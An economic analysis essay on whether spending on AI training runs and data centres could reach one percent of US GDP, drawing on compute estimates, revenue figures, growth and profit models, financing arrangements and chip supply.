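A training run costs much less than a developer's yearly computing because the developer also uses its chips for many other things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to answering users and about $5 billion to research and development. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest was research compute, including experiments, smaller models and unreleased runs.

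Research compute is therefore a larger part of the total than Cottier and colleagues' estimate implies. They put the ratio of a model's whole development to its final run at 1.2 to 4, but they counted only the work behind one model. A company's research budget also pays for ideas that lead nowhere and for models that are years away. Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 looks closer to what OpenAI spent, although she also included salaries and data.

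Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on answering users, a split of 60 to 40. The first figure comes from a report in The Information on the company's training spending. The second is inferred from Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40 percent, which imply that serving customers cost roughly 60 percent of revenue. Both figures date from shortly before the end of the year and could be slightly off.

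The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, yet the share of its computing used to serve customers seems to have fallen. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went on serving customers and most went on research and development. Anthropic may have used some of its new revenue to expand research, or found cheaper ways to run its models. The 2025 split is also only an outside estimate, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

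If research and development took about $6 billion in those six months, and a quarter of that went on final runs, all of Anthropic's final runs cost about $1.5 billion. The one-quarter share is a guess based on the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. The total suggests that a single run could have cost $1 billion in 2026 without any public estimate of its cost, but it doesn't suggest that any run cost $10 billion.

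It is also becoming harder to say where a final training run ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers get more and more of their improvements from techniques they apply after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular kinds of task. An estimate that covers only the initial training misses this work, and the error grows as developers put more computing into later stages. Including those stages could plausibly double the estimated cost of a run, but it could not make up a difference of several hundredfold.

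How a developer divides its computing among jobs affects how much it must spend before one run costs one percent of US GDP. If its largest run takes a tenth of its yearly computing budget, the developer would have to spend 10 percent of GDP on computing every year to reach that threshold. That is $3.3 trillion, more than three times what TrendForce expects all nine cloud companies to invest in 2026. A developer could instead concentrate its machines on one run, as a government might in an emergency, but so far companies have found it better to spread their computing over many smaller jobs.

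### Did anyone spend $1 billion on a run by 2025?

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, but no public estimate for a run that year is that high. Grok 4, which used more computation than almost any other 2025 model, cost about $450 million. Inflation makes the gap slightly larger, because $1 billion in 2020 was worth about $1.2 billion in 2025.

But Cotra priced runs at rental rates, which gives estimates about twice as high as Cottier and colleagues' method. At rental rates, Grok 4 cost roughly $900 million, so the forecast was only slightly too high, and an undisclosed run may well have met it.

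Even a miss by a factor of two is small compared with the growth Cotra predicted. She expected a 250-fold increase in five years, from about $4 million (the middle of her range for 2020) to $1 billion, and the actual increase was more than 100-fold. At the growth rates seen since GPT-4, a factor of two is between seven months and a year of growth.

After 2025, Cotra's path slows to a doubling about every two years, but there is no sign of that slowdown yet. Anthropic spent almost four times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and it spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two combined. If the largest training run cost $1 billion at the end of 2026 and costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will overtake Cotra's path during 2027.

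## How much would it be rational to spend on AI?

Economic theory does not tie investment in a technology to any fixed share of GDP. To maximize profit, a company should keep investing until the next dollar brings in less than a dollar, after allowing for risk and delay. For AI, this rule can justify spending anything from a small fraction of one percent of GDP to more than 20 percent, depending mainly on how much work AI will do and how much of the value its developers can keep. There is also an economic case for a ceiling, because returns diminish and developers must spend the money long before most of the revenue arrives.

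### What automated work is worth

Cotra's idea of a profit-based limit takes only a few assumptions to work out. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. The expected profit from automating some of their work is

yearly profit = wage bill × share of work automated × share of value kept × chance of success

The share of value kept is what remains for developers after customers have taken their part and developers have paid to run the models.

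Suppose that the profits last ten years and that investors want a return of 15 percent a year. A profit of $1 a year is then worth about $5 at the moment it begins. If developers spread their investment over five years, they can spend about as much each year as the yearly profit they expect, and still break even. (The limit is about a quarter lower if no profit arrives until the five years are over.)

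| | Work automated | Value kept | Chance of success | Break-even spending per year | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little work | 5% | 5% | 50% | $62.5 billion | 0.19% | 0.05% |
| A fifth of work | 20% | 10% | 50% | $500 billion | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Half of work | 50% | 20% | 50% | $2.5 trillion | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| All work | 100% | 30% | 50% | $7.5 trillion | 23% | 6.4% |

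Developers could rationally spend 120 times as much in the last row as in the first, although the chance of success is the same in both. Even a small chance of a very large gain can justify a lot of spending. If developers had a 2 percent chance of automating all work and would keep 30 percent of the value, they could spend $300 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of US GDP.

The share of value that developers keep is probably the hardest input to estimate, because competition between them could leave customers with most of the benefit. The wage bill is also only a rough measure of the total value, because cheap AI labour could produce much more than today's workers do but could also drive down the price of the work.

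The table shows the most that developers could spend without expecting a loss. The most profitable amount is lower, because each additional dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before. In the second row, success would bring in $1 trillion a year, worth $5 trillion at the start. Suppose the chance of success is *S* ÷ (*S* + $200 billion), where *S* is total spending. The first $200 billion gives a 50 percent chance, and the next $200 billion raises it to only 67 percent. Developers would break even at $4.8 trillion, but their expected profit is highest at $800 billion. Spread over five years, that is $160 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of US GDP.

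If success meant automating all work, as in the last row, the prize would be 15 times as large, but the most profitable total spending would be only 4.6 times as large, at about $3.7 trillion. Diminishing returns therefore narrow the range of sensible budgets, but they don't set a ceiling at any particular share of GDP. These amounts cover everything developers spend on AI, so a single training run would cost much less.

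### How the GATE model decides what to invest

The example treats the size of the economy as fixed. Epoch AI's GATE model (short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) lets it respond to AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research. Better chips only improve new purchases, while better algorithms get more out of every chip already installed.
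2. More computation automates more tasks. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in computation (adjusted for better algorithms) automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. If the whole transition takes four tenfold increases, each one automates a quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. Computers that are not training models run "digital workers", copies of the AI that do the automated tasks.
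3. People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output, and some of the output pays for more investment.

The tasks in the model complement each other, so the work that AI cannot yet do holds back the rest of the economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give households the best possible consumption over time. The planner values consumption today as well as in the future, so it never puts all output into AI.

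Adjustment costs are the other brake. They represent the difficulty of expanding chip factories and supply chains quickly. If *x* is the amount of new computing bought in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, the price rises above normal by a factor of

((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ*ax*)

Here *a* sets how soon the extra cost appears, and χ sets how steeply it rises. GATE uses values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, new computing equal to a tenth of the stock costs 10 percent more than normal. The price rises to 2.3 times normal for computing equal to the whole stock, and to 7 times normal for three times the stock. The penalty depends on the speed of expansion, so it falls once the stock has grown. The penalty therefore slows the rise in spending but doesn't permanently limit spending as a share of GDP.

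Even with these costs, the planner invests heavily. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports that the default settings put 20 percent of world output into AI immediately, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho gave the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24 percent of gross world product. Investment is this high because the wage bill is so large. If full automation is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, reaching it even one year sooner can justify a huge amount of spending.

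Epoch AI's model has optional settings for some of the reasons that real investment might be lower. One makes research less productive, to represent companies that don't receive all the benefits of their discoveries. Potlogea and Ho found that making research ten times less effective barely changed the model's investment for 2025. When they also added a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, investment fell to about 15 percent of gross world product. That is still almost 20 times the share that the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026.

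The research setting is a weak test of how much companies would invest. It lowers the return on research but not the return on chips, so it leaves out the possibility that customers keep most of the value of automated work. In the earlier example's terms, GATE's planner keeps 100 percent of the value, while a company that expected to keep 10 percent would invest far less.

There are other reasons to doubt the numbers. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump to 20 percent unrealistic, and notes that the model lets AI replace all human labour without robots or other equipment. The default settings also make the world economy grow 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The investment figure is so high because the model assumes the planner can count on this kind of growth, so anyone who rejects the growth forecast has reason to doubt the investment figure too. Epoch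 AI warns in the documentation that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they add that the harms from AI development count against spending more. They could not identify the main reason for the gap between the model and reality. GATE is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that, if full automation is achievable, standard growth theory gives no reason for society to stop at one percent of GDP. This conclusion does not cover what a profit-seeking developer would do.

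### The most profitable training run

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that trains a large language model (LLM) and sells its output. The output comes in tokens, short pieces of text. The company has no competitors, and its profit is

profit = *t* × (ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*) − (6*nd* + 2*nt*) ÷ *E*

The first part is revenue, the number of tokens sold (*t*) times their price. The price rises with the model's quality (*q*) and falls as the company sells more tokens. The second part is the cost of computing. A model with *n* parameters takes about 6*nd* FLOP to train on *d* tokens and 2*nt* FLOP to produce *t* tokens. Each dollar buys *E* FLOP, so a larger model costs more to train and to run.

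In the model, quality rises slowly with size, in proportion to roughly the 0.3 power of *n*, and the amount of data has to grow in proportion to size. Doubling the quality therefore takes an AI model ten times as large trained on ten times as much data, which requires about 100 times as much computation. Whether this is worth paying for depends on *f*, which converts quality into the price customers will pay. In Hao and Merrill's default case, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. In their most permissive case, the price rises in proportion to quality.

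Hao and Merrill combine this with Epoch AI's estimates that computation per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. In the default case, profitable training spending can then grow at most 4.11-fold a year. In the most permissive case, they give a limit of 7.59-fold, although their formula produces about 8.6. Computation in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year, which they conclude is too fast in the default case. Growth that fast would be profitable only if the price rose almost in proportion to quality.

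But this conclusion compares fivefold growth in FLOP with limits on growth in dollars. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives spending growth of about 3.6-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.5-fold. Both are below even the default limit, so recent growth does not exceed the model's bounds.

The limits are only upper bounds, so spending below them can still be unprofitable. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a more useful rule. If a one percent rise in quality raises the price customers will pay by *e* percent, the most profitable training budget is at most about 0.3 × *e* times the revenue from the model. In the most permissive case, *e* is close to 1 for a high-quality model, so training should take no more than about 30 percent of revenue. In the default case, *e* falls as quality improves, and the most profitable training budget rises by roughly the same dollar amount each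 year instead of multiplying.

Under the 30 percent rule, a model that cost $330 billion to train, the one-percent threshold, would have to earn about $1.1 trillion over its life. Whether it could earn that much depends much more on how much work customers would pay to have it do than on today's GDP.

The profit function leaves out several things that could raise or lower this figure. It holds the number of potential customers fixed, although the real market is growing quickly. It also excludes the possibility that better models speed up research on chips and algorithms. Hao and Merrill also consider a developer that has run out of training data. Better chips then reduce the best training budget, because they make the same run cheaper and the developer has no more data for a larger one. If chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in computation would require fivefold growth in spending, which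 would be too fast even in the most permissive case.

### What cloud companies must expect

The opposite approach is to assume that the companies' spending is rational and work out what they must believe about AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) do this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The five companies' capex was $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter put it at $755 billion in 2026, based on company forecasts, and themselves estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027 (3.4 percent of US GDP).

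In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that the companies replace a quarter of their AI equipment every year. If $155 billion was just enough to replace worn-out equipment in 2022, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2.45 trillion. If *B* is the factor by which productivity rises, this spending has to cover the first year's replacement, the expansion to the new level, and three more years of replacement at that level:

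$2,452 billion = $620 billion × (0.25 + (*B* − 1) + 0.75*B*)

The solution is *B* ≈ 2.7, which means these companies are investing too much unless AI has made their capital about 2.7 times as productive. On a conference call with The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter stressed that the 2.7-fold increase applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy.

Raising the stock of equipment from $620 billion to $1.67 trillion adds about $1.05 trillion of equipment, which would have to earn about $420 billion a year after power and staff costs. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 percent return, and the equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year, so it has to earn 40 percent of its value each year.

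Their estimate assumes that all of the five companies' 2022 capex was AI investment. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such totals include spending unrelated to AI, and that the growing use of leased data centres makes them harder to interpret. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued at the same level, the formula would give a 4.4-fold productivity increase instead of 2.7-fold, so the companies' expectations would have to be even higher.

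Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and the same again in 2030. Under these assumptions, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and the AI sector makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. In a version without construction delays, the best investment in 2028 is $1.7 trillion. In 2029 it rises to $5.8 trillion (17 percent of current US GDP) if there is a new boom and falls to about $740 billion (2.2 percent) if there isn't.

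This is a strong argument against a fixed ceiling, because the same companies, following the same rule, could sensibly spend very different shares of GDP. Even after the boom, the share would depend on how much of the economy AI made up. In the model, a mature AI sector spends about 21 percent of its output on replacing equipment, which would be about 1.7 percent of GDP if AI made up 8 percent of the economy and about 8 percent if AI made up 39 percent.

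The method cannot show that current spending is rational, because it assumes this from the start. As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, it identifies the boom managers believe in, and managers can be wrong, as Britain's railway investors were. Each company's spending could also make sense on its own even if the total did not.

### When rivals spend too much together

Part of what a company gains by investing comes from its rivals. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium each spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each then has a 20 percent chance of winning $1 trillion, for an expected profit of $40 billion, so the spending is rational for each company. But the market is worth the same however much they spend. If they could agree to halve their budgets, each would have the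 same chance of winning and would keep another $80 billion.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, applies this idea to AI. Companies in the model compete for a few dominant positions. Using company accounts and published deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, because lower prices then attract fewer new customers and more of the new capacity takes business from rivals.

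If these ratios applied to the $957 billion that TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to invest in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $640 billion (1.9 percent of US GDP) or $320 billion (just under 1 percent), depending on the ratio. By this argument, the boom would be smaller, but even the lower figure is more than twice what the five American companies spent in 2022.

Rivalry raises spending above the efficient level, which weakens any claim that companies will stop once further investment is wasteful. It also makes a crash more likely. In the model, companies rush to borrow and invest early, which leaves them vulnerable if revenue falls short. Larger booms end in deeper busts because specialised AI hardware is hard to sell for other uses. A race can therefore push spending above a sensible ceiling for a while and then well below it.

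GATE's optional setting for research implies that companies may instead spend too little. Rivals may copy a discovery, so the company that pays for it has less reason to fund research than society does. Companies could therefore build too many data centres while doing too little of the research that others can copy. A monopolist might also invest less to keep prices high. Wachter and Wachter mention both possibilities, and also estimate the required productivity increase if every company expects to be the only survivor. It is then twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle. The companies cannot all be right, but even the lowest estimate implies a large boom.

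### What developers earn

Revenue is the best available test of these arguments, because it measures what customers pay for AI today. Anthropic's run rate, or recent revenue annualized, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together, that is about $131 billion a year.

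Revenue run rates are imprecise. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, but its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the later, lower figure partly to a different accounting treatment.

The combined $131 billion that customers are already paying is 0.26 percent of the world's wage bill. That is about the same as the 0.25 percent developers would keep if they succeeded, in the first row of the earlier table, but the table counts profit and the $131 billion is revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned.

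A loss of this kind doesn't show that the spending is irrational, because much of it pays for future models. Revenue growth is more informative. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that the two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Customers switching between the two companies don't affect the combined figure. Few companies of this size have grown so quickly, which is evidence against the view that AI is worth too little to justify much more investment.

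Growth has since slowed. The combined run rate rose by only about 25 percent over roughly the next three months, equivalent to 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth might slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A few months is too short a period to establish a trend, especially when a new model can change it.

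If revenue kept growing 2.4-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, training's share of revenue would rise by almost half every year. Anthropic's final training runs may have cost roughly $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026, about 9 percent of its revenue. At those growth rates, the share would pass 30 percent, the most that the profit function allows, in a little over three years. Profit would then limit the growth of training spending, whatever share of GDP it had reached.

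A training run that cost one percent of US GDP, or about $330 billion, would have to earn $1.1 trillion, more than eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year from all their models. You and Bye think that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stopped improving, because more customers would keep adopting it. If an industry of that size spent 30 percent of its revenue on training, it would spend $300 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of current US GDP. But that total would include every developer's training runs, and any single run would cost far less.

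The cloud companies' investment is a harder case. Wachter and Wachter's assumptions require $420 billion a year from the new equipment alone. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, less than half of that, and some of this revenue pays for staff, power and research instead of hardware. But AI also helps Meta and Alphabet sell advertising, and that revenue isn't counted as generative AI revenue. The market would close most or all of the gap if it tripled again in the next year, but not if it grew at OpenAI's recent pace.

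Developers are making spending commitments that assume continued growth. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, which is a third more than its current revenue run rate but only 0.33 percent of US GDP. A company can therefore take a very large risk relative to its revenue while spending well under one percent of GDP.

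GATE is the hardest of these accounts to test. Its planner invests for value expected years later, so low revenue today doesn't refute GATE. Actual investors either are less confident than the planner or expect to keep much less of the value.

### Would a larger economy raise the ceiling?

If AI makes the economy larger, the same share of GDP is more money. Wachter and Wachter's 5 to 58 percentage points of additional growth would raise one percent of US GDP from $330 billion to between $347 billion and $521 billion, not counting growth that would have happened anyway.

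Before spending reaches the ceiling, the effect is small. At 3.5-fold annual growth, training costs rise by 58 percent in less than five months. Even if GDP grew by 30 percent a year, faster than any large economy ever has, a training run would reach one percent of US GDP in 5.9 years instead of 4.8.

Once spending reaches the ceiling, GDP growth matters much more, because spending can then rise only as fast as GDP. If GDP grows 5 percent a year, the ceiling takes 14 years to double in dollar terms. At 30 percent it takes less than three, and developers can use the additional money to automate more work and raise output again, which is the feedback loop in GATE. With growth that fast, spending could stay under a fixed share of GDP without slowing AI much.

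However, developers have to pay for the machines before earning revenue from them. Suppose every dollar they spend this year brings in $2 next year, and spending grows 3.5-fold a year from $100 billion. Next year they spend $350 billion but receive only $200 billion, so they need $150 billion from outside. The year after, they spend $1.225 trillion and receive $700 billion, so they need $525 billion, or 1.6 percent of US GDP. If spending only doubled each year, revenue would cover it. Growing faster than that requires investors who are willing to wait for their returns, even though every dollar spent earns a profit.

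Lenders may stop funding AI before the productivity gains arrive. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, concludes that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Productivity gains take time to appear in GDP because businesses have to reorganise their work around AI. So far the AI buildout has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, which would raise a ceiling of one percent of GDP by only about $1 billion.

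In one scenario in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, productivity gains stop partway because there isn't enough demand to justify more capacity, even though the technology could still improve. The simulation includes two kinds of household that spend different shares of any extra income. If automation moves income from workers to owners of capital who spend less of it, companies can produce more than they can sell, and investment would then level off.

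If AI raises output while investors are still willing to pay for the next generation of machines, the gains can fund further growth and the ceiling rises in dollars. If funding runs short before then, developers have to slow down, the gains arrive later, and the ceiling stays close to one percent of current GDP.

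## Could money, chips or power run out first?

Shortages of money, chips or electricity could each stop AI spending from growing before it reached a fixed share of GDP. In late 2026, memory chips were most clearly in short supply, and the largest cloud companies had little spare cash left. These shortages mostly limit how fast spending can rise. The level of spending is limited more loosely, by how much the whole economy saves and invests.

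### Paying for the planned data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre site drawing one gigawatt costs $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The projection for the Brookings Institution has US companies completing 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at that price. Another $2.8 trillion goes towards 118 gigawatts that open later, so total investment from 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. Spending in 2025 and 2026 was well below that average. If it came to $800 billion over the two years, spending in the remaining six would have to average about 4 percent of GDP.

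The largest cloud companies may no longer be able to pay for their capital spending (capex) from their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which excludes Oracle, puts the other four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, at $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, although Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and a build-up of inventory.

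The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all six companies it examined, including SpaceX, and no recovery until 2029, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.

A company without spare cash can still borrow or sell shares. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plans, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year, about $270 billion more than in 2026. Outside investors will have to fund any part of that increase that cash from the companies' operations doesn't cover.

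### Leases, private credit and special-purpose vehicles

Cloud companies used to own most of their data centres, but they now rent many from developers and investment funds. These owners pay for construction partly with private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it.

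Meta used this method for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana. As Van Nieuwerburgh describes in the March draft, Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion towards a site worth $30 billion. That is $15 billion per gigawatt, enough for the buildings and power supply but probably not for the chips, which would cost about $56 billion more.

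Meta will rent the site under five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave when any lease ends, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed value, Meta must pay the difference. US accounting rules let Meta keep both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will certainly have to pay one or the other. In return, Meta bears the cost of a higher interest rate. The joint venture pays 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the loan.

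These arrangements make much more money available. Meta can use a $30 billion site while its remaining equity in it is worth only about $0.6 billion. Investors who would not lend to an unrated AI developer will lend against rent from Meta. The March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion cloud companies need to grow from 2025 to 2028. Private credit alone would supply about $800 billion.

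But someone still bears the risk. With 90 percent debt, a 10 percent fall in the site's value wipes out the owners' equity. The guarantee then protects the lenders by passing much of the loss back to Meta, probably when demand for AI has fallen and Meta's other data centres are worth less too. The rating agency Moody's found that the cloud companies had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of them off their balance sheets.

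The same practice makes it harder to test whether spending has a ceiling. When an SPV builds a data centre and a cloud company rents it, the cloud company's capex may not include it, so the published totals may understate how much the industry is investing.

### The Bank of England's warning

In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The Bank of England was more worried by November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. The financing is circular because chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers invest in one another and buy one another's products. A fall in demand for AI could therefore hurt a company's sales, its investments and its customers' ability to pay all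 at once.

The Bank of England expects the cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimates that the companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, or 12 percent of US GDP, though these will fall due over many years.

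Borrowing can't keep growing this fast for long. If AI bond issuance doubled every year and the rest of the market stayed the same size, AI's share would rise from 8 percent to about 15 percent in 2027, 26 percent in 2028 and 41 percent in 2029. Lenders spread their money across industries to limit their losses, so they would probably demand much higher interest rates well before it reached that level. The companies could sell stock or use private credit instead, but the Bank expects them to draw more on those markets in 2027 as well.

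The Bank adds that AI investment may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. Higher rates discourage some investments much more than others. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, AI equipment has to earn 40 percent of its value a year, mostly because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Raising investors' required return by one percentage point increases this to 41 percent, a rise of only 2.5 percent. On a 20-year loan at Hyperion's rate, one extra point raises the yearly payments by 8 percent. An AI boom could therefore push up rates and reduce investment in housing and factories for some time before the higher rates stopped companies from buying chips.

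A loss of investor confidence could stop developers sooner. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, though prices then partly recovered. After a fall like that, developers who need new funding every few months could run short of money even if the economy had plenty of savings.

### How much does the economy save and invest?

Total investment sets an outer limit on AI spending. US private investment is 18.6 percent of GDP, the sum of Furman's 2.5 percent for computing-related investment and 16.1 percent for everything else. If AI investment averaged 3.63 percent of GDP, as in the Brookings projection, it would equal about a fifth of the current total.

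To go beyond 18.6 percent, the country would have to consume less or borrow more from abroad, since investment must equal national saving plus the net inflow of foreign money. US households, companies and governments have together saved roughly 17 to 18 percent of GDP in recent years. Most of that saving goes to replacing buildings and machines that wear out.

AI could not take all of this. If it took half, as railways did in Britain in 1847, AI spending would reach 9.3 percent of GDP. That is a rough estimate of the most AI could absorb without an unusual rise in saving or foreign borrowing, and is well above anything the industry has spent.

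The bound is much looser for the world as a whole. Martens's figures imply that the world invests about a quarter of its output, or roughly $30 trillion a year. The $957 billion that nine cloud companies are likely to spend in 2026 is about 3 percent of that. Companies can also raise money in one country and build in another, so American saving doesn't set a hard limit even on American data centres.

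However, the bound matters a great deal for a single training run. A developer with a fifth of the industry's machines could spend one percent of GDP on a run only if the industry spent about 18 percent, which is almost all US private investment. Aschenbrenner's figure of $8 trillion for AI investment in 2030 would exceed all US private investment and take about a quarter of the world's investment.

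### Why larger investments take longer

Even when savings are plentiful, turning them into computers can take years. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this delay would soon slow the growth of computing, for two connected reasons.

The first is that investors don't know what a much larger model will earn. A company that goes directly from $10 billion of computing to $1 trillion risks the whole trillion. If it stops at $100 billion to see how the products sell, it can give up after losing a tenth as much. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time. It cites the disbelief of investors and chip makers when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

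The second reason is that each step takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but larger orders require new data centres, then new power plants, and finally new chip factories. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time, which is the delay between planning a project and using it. It also shows each investment as a share of 2026 US GDP.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in computing | Share of US GDP | Lead time |
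|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | Less than 0.0001% | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.0001% to 0.003% | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 0.009% | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 0.03% to 0.09% | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 0.09% | 2 years |
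| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 0.9% | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI says each tenfold increase in computing adds a year to lead times. In its example, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects the date to slip to about 2035.

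Five years is a long delay for an increase of less than two tenfold steps, which should add less than two years to the lead time. A five-year delay makes sense if a developer finishes each step before placing orders for the next. Going from $15 billion to $150 billion might then take three or four years, and going on to $1 trillion another five, so the trillion-dollar cluster would be finished in about 2034. The delay would be much shorter if the developer placed orders for the second step while still building the first.

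By August 2026 companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026). At the end of September Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. These advance orders weaken the claim that investors will wait for results at every step. They also support the claim about lead times, because a company has little reason to order so far ahead if it can get chips quickly.

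Epoch AI raises objections to both halves of its own argument. Investors might learn to predict a model's earnings before it reaches customers. Builders can also move faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has raised the money. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but says the effect could be half as large as its estimate.

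Spending has not yet slowed. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, nearly four times as much. Later in the decade, it will become clearer whether spending can keep growing, because growth will then depend on chip factories that companies had to start building years before.

### Chips and memory in 2026

Factories have so far kept increasing their output of AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Most of that increase came from shipping about 65 percent more chips, and the rest came from more powerful designs.

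Nvidia has been reserving supplies far ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Based on Nvidia's revenue and gross margin, the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to supply. The commitments would cover more than three years at that rate, or about a year and a half if costs kept doubling every year.

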